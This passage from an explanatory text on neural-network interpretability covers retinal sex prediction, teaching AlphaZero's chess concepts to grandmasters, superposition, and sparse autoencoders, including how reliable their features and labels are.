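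The researchers then combined the measurements in a weighted sum, penalizing large weights as Hinton did in the family-tree network. To test this formula, they fitted the weights to everyone except one person, predicted that person's sex, and repeated this for each person. The AUC was 0.78 on about 110 young adults. Unlike with a network's hidden layers, people can see directly which measurements the formula uses and how. Women tended to have a more oval disc, an upper artery closer to the fovea, and more green and blue in the color around the disc.

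Dieck and colleagues found the vessel angles by a different method. They slid a gray square across each photograph and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs. They then studied hundreds of confidently classified pictures and noticed the angles at which vessels leave the disc. Two groups found the same feature, one starting from anatomy and the other from a network, which is good evidence that it is real. Dieck and colleagues had also standardized the colors before training, which removed most of the color signal, so two networks can reach similar answers from partly different cues.

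The differences seem to develop around puberty. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, followed 109 schoolchildren and took 54 measurements of each child's right eye every year. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at an average age of 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. With so few children, the first two figures are indistinguishable from guessing, but the later rise is less likely to be chance. A flaw in the photographs also seems an unlikely cause, since it would have to grow as the children got older.

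Even at age 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and the two groups overlapped on all five. Including measurements that showed no significant difference still improved the prediction. This is another case where weak cues are useful in combination, but here people can name the cues.

The same group applied the method to residents of Kumejima, an island in southwestern Japan. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024), by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, describes a formula that uses 42 measurements to score each eye from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). The 838 men averaged 0.35 and the 815 women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. The reported accuracy of 80.4% is probably an AUC, because scores that overlap this much correspond to an AUC of about 0.81 and an accuracy of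 about 74%.

The researchers wanted to know what the score means beyond predicting sex. Height was related to the score only because men are taller and have lower scores. The correlation was −0.40 across all participants, but 0.01 among men and −0.04 among women. Eyeball length correlated weakly with the score within each sex (−0.12 and −0.13), though among men the correlation disappeared once the researchers took the individual measurements into account.

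Smoking gave a similar result to height in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026). Smokers had more masculine scores overall, but not among men or women separately. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine scores than other women. The researchers had expected the opposite, because female hormones are thought to protect against both conditions. Only 27 women had diabetes, and when the analysis included all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the score. The score combines named features with known weights, but what it means remains unclear.

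### What the gap measures

The difference between 0.97 for the network and 0.78 for the formula is a poor estimate of how much accuracy an explainable method loses, partly because the photographs came from different people. Poplin and colleagues tested their network on British and American adults with an average age of about 57, while the Japanese participants averaged about 26. The amount of training data differed even more, and networks depend heavily on it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on a few thousand photographs and got much lower scores.

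| Method | Photographs used for training or fitting | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 (two test sets) |
| Measurements, young Japanese adults | about 110 | 0.78 |
| Measurements, Kumejima residents aged 40 and over | 1,653 | 0.80 |

The formula fitted to about 110 eyes scored higher than a network trained on thirty times as many photographs, so on small collections, using a method people can understand may not reduce performance. But the measurements gained little from the larger Kumejima sample, while the networks in the table kept improving with more data. This suggests that the measurements leave something out, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study. Estimating any loss in performance properly would require applying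 both methods to the same photographs.

Researchers disagree about what is missing from current explanations of these predictions. Yamashita and colleagues think that networks judge from many parameters together, so people should keep measuring more of them. Dieck and colleagues suspect that networks use features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us". Korot and colleagues doubt that people will ever identify the features, because a network can combine patterns across billions of pixels.

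By the bell-curve formula, going from an AUC of 0.78 to 0.97 means raising d from 1.09 to 2.66, which takes about six times as many independent cues of the same average strength. That would be a few hundred measurements instead of a few dozen. People could list them, but nobody could keep them all in mind while looking at an eye. The results so far neither require nor rule out a feature that people could not conceive of.

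### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues used their network mainly to generate hypotheses. They made saliency maps and adjusted photographs step by step to make the network's output more male or more female. Attackers make adversarial examples in a similar way, but Delavari and colleagues wanted changes that people could see. The more "male" versions had a more prominent optic disc and extra tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels.

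They drew up 14 hypotheses from these pictures, including that men's vessels have more branches. Nine held up when tested on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the disc was also darker in men.

The second round of tests was important because, even if men's and women's eyes were identical, 14 tests at the usual 5% level would have about an even chance of producing at least one false discovery. Delavari and colleagues criticize the 2020 Japanese study for testing some 40 measurements without allowing for this. Still, the darker area around the disc fits the color differences that Yamashita and colleagues found. Some of the five results are related, because vessels with more branches usually have more branching points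 and a greater total length. The results describe differences between men's and women's eyes, but they do not prove that the network relied on those differences.

A follow-up shows how uncertain such evidence is without the later steps. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from images of eyes damaged by diabetes and reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that the disease may affect the sexes differently. But their 2023 paper mentions an earlier study in which the most useful regions were also the disc for men and the area around the fovea for women, so the pattern may not be specific to diabetes.

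In 2023 the team also tested whether people could learn the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images a man's and a woman's retinal images side by side and asked them to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly better than guessing.

In about 15 minutes of training, participants watched a short presentation on the differences and practiced on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each. Both groups then scored about 66%, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). The AUC measures how often the male eye is correctly chosen from a random male-female pair, so 66% is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66. The network that had inspired the training scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on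 the other. People came close to its level but remained far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' network.

Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. It taught about 200 people to look at features such as the angle between two veins, and gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback. They averaged 54% correct on the 50 test photographs, and the best reached around 70%. The quiz showed one eye at a time, which is harder than comparing two and explains part of the difference, but 54% would still correspond to an AUC of only about 0.56. Practice with feedback was evidently not enough on its own, so the choice of features may have mattered. In both experiments, ophthalmologists did no better than people who had never studied a retina.

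## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Delavari and colleagues could teach people to tell a man's retina from a woman's because they had first put some of the differences into words. In chess, researchers have tried to teach people a network's knowledge without describing it in words. The network belongs to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself.

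AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and spends most of its computation on the promising ones.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be calculated accurately from AlphaZero's activations, even though it never saw a human game. AlphaZero could not have picked these concepts up from players' games, so some of them apparently come from the game itself. Since AlphaZero plays better than any person, it may also have concepts that people lack. Chess is well suited to looking for such concepts because players have recorded what they know for centuries, and because researchers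 can measure whether an idea leads to better moves.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for these extra concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

### Finding a concept in lines of play

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in a hidden layer. They looked only for concepts that motivate a plan, meaning a sequence of moves. Nobody had to label any positions, because AlphaZero's search already ranks some sequences above others. The method has four steps:

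1. Find positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. (A gap of 75 points means that the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.) This favors ideas that the network acquired late in training.
2. Run the search from such a position. Keep the line of play it prefers and a clearly worse one.
3. Record the activations of one hidden layer after each move t, giving z⁺ₜ for the good line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one.
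4. Find the weights v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, for which v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every t.

Keeping the total size of the weights small leaves most of them at zero. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 2, 2) for the good line, and (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 3, 2) for the worse one. The differences are (2, 0, −1) and (2, −1, 0). The condition in step 4 would allow v to be all zeros, so suppose also that the good line has to lead by at least 1 at each step. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) achieve this with a total size of 0.5. Without the first neuron, the smallest weights that work are (0, −1, −1), with a total size of 2. The smallest solution therefore uses only the first neuron.

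Many directions are consistent with a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues also compared the good line with worse lines that branch off later. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

Schut and colleagues decided which layers to search by passing 17,184 positions through the network and counting the independent directions the activations occupied. In layer 19, which has 16,384 neurons, grandmasters' games occupied 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's 8,269. In layer 23 the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The raw descriptions of the positions, which are the network's input, showed no such difference (730 and 728), so the researchers argue that the gap is not just due to AlphaZero's games being more varied. This is only a rough check, because positions can vary in ways that the input count misses.

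*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to look in late layers. In a different network that plays at grandmaster level, Lomasov and colleagues detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain something new, or they may hold the familiar concepts in a form that is harder to detect. The deeper layers may also depend on familiar patterns of pieces, since Lomasov and colleagues note that the network struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

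### Teachable and new

Many of the directions the search finds are useless because they match known concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed most of these with two filters.

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected positions in which v gives a higher value along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a worse one at every step. The student was the most recent version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of positions improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

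The second filter compares each remaining concept with human games. Schut and colleagues took the activations that grandmasters' games produce in AlphaZero's network and found the directions that account for most of their variation. They did the same for AlphaZero's own games, then tried to rebuild the concept's vector v from the first k directions of each set. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) and that the main direction is (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. Rebuilding v from the human direction leaves an error of 0.8, but using AlphaZero's leaves an error of only 0.6, so the concept would count as new. In the study, a concept had to pass this comparison for every k tested, and 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed. Of every 1,000 directions, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

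"New" here means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. A grandmaster might already know a "new" idea but rarely get to play it, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it works.

### The grandmasters' scores

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, they chose a move in four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the positions to the first or third phase at random, and never named or described the concepts to the players.

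Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, though this total seems to count the first-phase puzzles twice. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The study does not match the scores to the names.)

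All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the lesson had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, eight or more of the ten scores that changed would still rise about one time in 18.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but the standard error doesn't fit their counts. Thirteen whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less conclusive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

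### A bishop's detour

In one position from the first phase, the grandmaster had White and moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the center. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

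That one square matters in a continuation that AlphaZero calculated, where White lets Black take the queen and gets a knight and a bishop in return. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and according to Schut and colleagues, White stands better. If the pawn were still on h7, White would have a losing position.

A second position for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero moves the queen to d2, and in one continuation it later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also found links between this concept's direction and those of known concepts for gaining space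 and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied the concept called it "not natural". He got none of four positions right before studying it and two of four afterwards.

### A concept, or just better moves?

Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. The Lichess post tentatively suggests that grandmasters often know such an idea, and even see it on the board, but miss a critical move when calculating. The queen sacrifice comes four moves after the bishop goes to g5, and a player who overlooks it has less reason to want the pawn on h6. On this view, the grandmasters already had AlphaZero's concepts but could not calculate as well as it did.

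The post also gives a simpler argument for AlphaZero's move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can trade knights and prepare to push a pawn to f5, and that push is weaker with a pawn on h6. A player could therefore solve the puzzle without thinking of the sacrifice, so a matching first move is rather weak evidence of what they have understood.

Nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen positions, so better calculation doesn't explain the improvement between the phases. But the grandmasters may have learned something more general than AlphaZero's ideas, such as to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet or strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for hidden ideas, so such a hint should affect them less than it would weaker players.

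A control group could have settled much of this. Its players would have studied equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that had no concept in common, then taken the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with their student networks. Networks trained on a concept's positions did better on new positions for that concept than networks trained on random positions. The networks trained on the concept also did better on random positions, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept. The grandmaster study had no such control group, and no group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between.

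Some evidence from language models suggests that concrete moves help more than concepts do. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave two models different kinds of help with 100 chess puzzles. Naming the relevant concept, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others), usually brought little improvement. Descriptions based on an engine's lines of play helped, and the lines themselves usually helped more. The grandmasters' situation was somewhat different, because they had to apply what they learned to new positions, while the models got help with the puzzle they were solving. The models were also given concepts that people had already named.

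### Beyond human knowledge, within human grasp

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint of the study, concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but could grasp. Showing that the knowledge is new to people and showing that they can grasp it require separate evidence.

The evidence that AlphaZero's ideas were foreign to the grandmasters is mixed. Before any teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the positions, so the ideas were not entirely foreign to them. They missed the rest, but the researchers had looked for positions that a slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong, and people can miss a move in a hard position for many reasons. Schut and colleagues suggest that much of the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them. This is a more modest claim than the one some researchers make about other networks,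 that they contain features with no human counterpart, and it fits the chess examples better.

The evidence that people can learn AlphaZero's concepts covers at most the ones the grandmasters saw. The first filter had already removed everything that a network could not learn from a few examples. Some of the discarded directions were surely worthless, but the filter would also have removed any useful concept that was very hard to teach. The method also assumes that a concept is a single direction using few neurons, so it would miss concepts that take another form. The study therefore doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even with the selected concepts, the grandmasters missed 27 of the 51 final positions.

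Passing the first filter also doesn't guarantee that a person can learn a concept. The student network was an earlier version of the same network, with the same design and much of the same experience. The grandmasters' scores fell on two of the 13 concepts, although such a student had learned both.

### Rules in words, and professionals who study with engines

Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment, but later work takes other approaches to the problem. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a language model to write short rules as computer code, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", without looking inside a chess engine. Anybody can read these rules, unlike a direction in layer 19. The method keeps the rules that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, it selects rules that tend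 to be true after that move and false after a worse one.

Each rule is tested on 24 new positions: eight that follow from the better move, eight that follow from the worse one, and eight that begin like the first group but then go wrong. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies. The best set of rules, from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.296, compared with 0.031 when the same model explained the moves without this method. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 0.35. The comparison with coin tossing is a little unfair, because a rule that gives the same answer for a whole family of similar positions scores zero, but it shows how little of an engine's preference these readable rules capture.

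Fifteen titled players compared the explanations and preferred those based on the selected rules in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, or no preference. On questions where every player who judged them agreed, the preference rate was 74.6%, but with an even wider interval.

People may also learn from engines without anyone extracting a concept first. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured "tension" in professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. It was fairly flat until 2007, rose from 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional. It then settled above its old level and close to that of a strong engine.

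The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were improving but far weaker, so neural networks can't be the whole cause. Cerioli and colleagues also had no comparable group of professionals who avoided engines. Still, if ordinary study with an engine can change how professionals play, it would be the natural alternative to compare with the concept method. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had studied with engines for years, yet at first they found only a quarter of the moves. It is unknown whether a few more hours of their usual study would have taught them as much as the selected positions did.

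## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and methods for separating them

The researchers who searched AlphaZero for chess concepts looked for directions in a hidden layer rather than single neurons. One reason to do this is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a network that classifies ImageNet photos, where one neuron responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

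### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, they came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable. Some neurons detect curves at a particular angle. Others puzzled the team at first, such as a family of neurons that respond when one side of a small patch is finely detailed and the other side is smooth. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects, because the background of a photo is often out of focus. The team had not anticipated this feature, but it takes only a sentence to describe.

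Researchers combined several kinds of evidence. Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation, using the same arithmetic that produces adversarial examples. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it activates the neuron. The researchers also collected photos that activate the neuron, drew artificial test images, and read the weights leading into it. For the curve detectors, they set all the weights by hand based on their understanding, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

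Olah and colleagues concluded that the cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Feature visualization produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Cars have neither whiskers nor fur, so these images are evidence against the neuron detecting something that cats and cars have in common, such as two round shapes side by side.

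Neurons that respond to unrelated things also make the rest of the network harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

InceptionV1 mixes cars with other things even though it can tell them apart. One layer has a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

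Language models also have such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which each neuron responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how superposition arises. Its input is a list of numbers, x, each of which stands for one feature. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller hidden layer, h, and then recover it:

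h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network recovers each feature using the same direction that represents it. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

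With five features and two hidden units, the network stores more features as they become sparser. If the features are always active, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

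Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If every direction has length 1 and there is no bias, then when feature 1 has a value of 1, the network's reading of each other feature is the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and feature 1's.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
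| 1, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3, after the ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the large negative errors without changing the correct output, but it leaves an interference of 0.31 with each neighbor. A negative bias can remove that too. If the directions are 20% longer and the bias is −0.45, a feature with a value of 1 is read as exactly 1 and its neighbors as 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 is then read as only 0.28, so a large negative bias distorts smaller values. The trained networks ended up with longer directions and a slight negative bias.

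The last row of the table shows what goes wrong when two features are active together. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a point exactly in the direction of feature 2, so the network's output mostly indicates feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only a tenth of the inputs with any active feature contain two or more, but if each is active half the time, 84% do. This is why interference is tolerable only between features that are rarely active.

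A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.04, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon.

The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the result applies to real networks. They also supplied the features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1.

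### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that no two features could overlap. The neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains one of four contexts, A, B, C or D, equally often, and each calls for a different next word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right word. A neuron that comes on only for A identifies the right word in that context but leaves three equally likely words in the others, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. A neuron that comes on for both A and B always leaves two equally likely words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so it predicts better. Training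 therefore favors the mixed neuron, which is harder to read, whereas in the linear layers described at the start it favored neither readable nor unreadable neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores its features in superposition, recovering them means finding more directions than the layer has neurons. This problem has more unknowns than equations, so it normally has no unique solution, but it can have one if most of the unknowns are zero.

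Bricken and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder for this. An autoencoder is a network whose target output is its own input. Here the input is x, the activations of one layer of the network under study. The first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ).

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by that feature's activity:

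x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term makes the features add up to the real activations. Many different combinations of features could do this, most of them with hundreds of features active at once. The second term penalizes activity so that the autoencoder uses few features for each input, but without the first term it would make every feature inactive. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

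The pentagon shows how the penalty determines which features an autoencoder uses. When features 1 and 3 are both at 1, the hidden layer contains the point (0.19, 0.59). An autoencoder with the five correct directions can rebuild that point exactly from features 1 and 3, with a penalty of 2λ, or from feature 2 alone at 0.62, with a penalty of 0.62λ. It uses feature 2, which is wrong in this case. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, feature 2 appears alone 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 appear together without the others, so the explanation with the smaller penalty is usually right.

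The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate every active feature. If one feature with strength a fully explains the activations, the total loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Some later designs, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activities.

After these methods separate out a feature, a person or a language model still has to interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it and proposing a label.

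### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the smallest language model they felt they could not understand, a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion sets of activations and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never came on in 100 million examples, and another 292 came on less than once in a million.

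One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens (the units into which a language model splits text), but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of languages. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (a correlation of 0.91).

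They chose that feature because it was easy to check. To judge more typical ones, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest responses. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it, while the median for features was 12. (In 2026 researchers disputed how unreadable such neurons really are.)

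Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence, but automated tests supported them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used it to predict which tokens the feature or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nobody had thought to look for some of the features. Three responded to base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. One of the three responded more strongly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The team eventually noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. It had seemed meaningless only because people cannot read base64 at sight. A smaller autoencoder with 512 features had a single base64 feature, and one with 16,384 had many more than three. Bricken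 and colleagues call this feature splitting, and it means that the number of features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never reproduces a layer exactly. To measure how much is lost, researchers replace the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's output and check how much worse the network predicts. In Anthropic's small model, the autoencoder with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

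The shortfall is larger in large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4, when run with a 16-million-feature autoencoder, predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. In GPT-2 small, a much earlier model, reconstructions lowered performance by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on data for the task being tested, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

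These autoencoders leave out information that the models use, whereas the formula for the clock-arithmetic network left out mostly noise. Some of this loss comes from a flaw in the autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues report that much of the error can be predicted from the original activations with a linear formula, so the autoencoder must be missing something systematic. It may be missing features that take up more than one direction. Some language models place numbers on a circle, which takes two directions, and an autoencoder that represents each feature as a single direction has to break the circle into separate pieces.

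The rest may come from the network itself. Reducing the shortfall in Anthropic's model from 21% to 5.5% took 32 times as many features, and Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of increasingly rare ones. The fourth of the five obstacles is that there are too many features for anyone to go through. Making the autoencoder bigger doesn't solve this, because at the extreme it would have one feature for every piece of data and explain nothing.

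### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Paired autoencoders shared only 30% of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B and 42% of their 32,000 features in the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

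Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions, so any single run misses features that people could have understood. The overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with autoencoder size. It was also higher for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a layer's activity but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

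A low overlap can exaggerate the disagreement, though. Say one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so by the 0.7 rule the two runs have no directions in common. Yet both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, so any vector built from one set can also be built from the other. The same freedom to rotate made the neurons unreadable in the example about pay.

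Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared, comparing only the decoder directions. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or, less often, in almost none. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered largely the same space.

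Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they activated. Descriptions of the unstable features were more superficial, with about 39% mentioning a substring (a fragment of a word or other text), compared with 11% for stable features.

So most of the disagreement between runs seems to come from the tool, which has to choose axes in a space where several choices work about equally well. The network may also contribute if some of its features have no preferred axes, as with a circle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that autoencoders can work well without reproducing the same features.

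### When a coffee feature responds to coffins

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so language models usually label them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested such labels in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 32 public autoencoders, one for each layer, each with about 32,000 features.

Some labels worked well. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret and sadness turned cheerful prompts into sad stories. Other labels failed when the researchers tried words the label writer had apparently not considered.

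| Label (shortened) | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| Coffee | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Morocco | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |
| Climate change | Almost 97% of all tokens |

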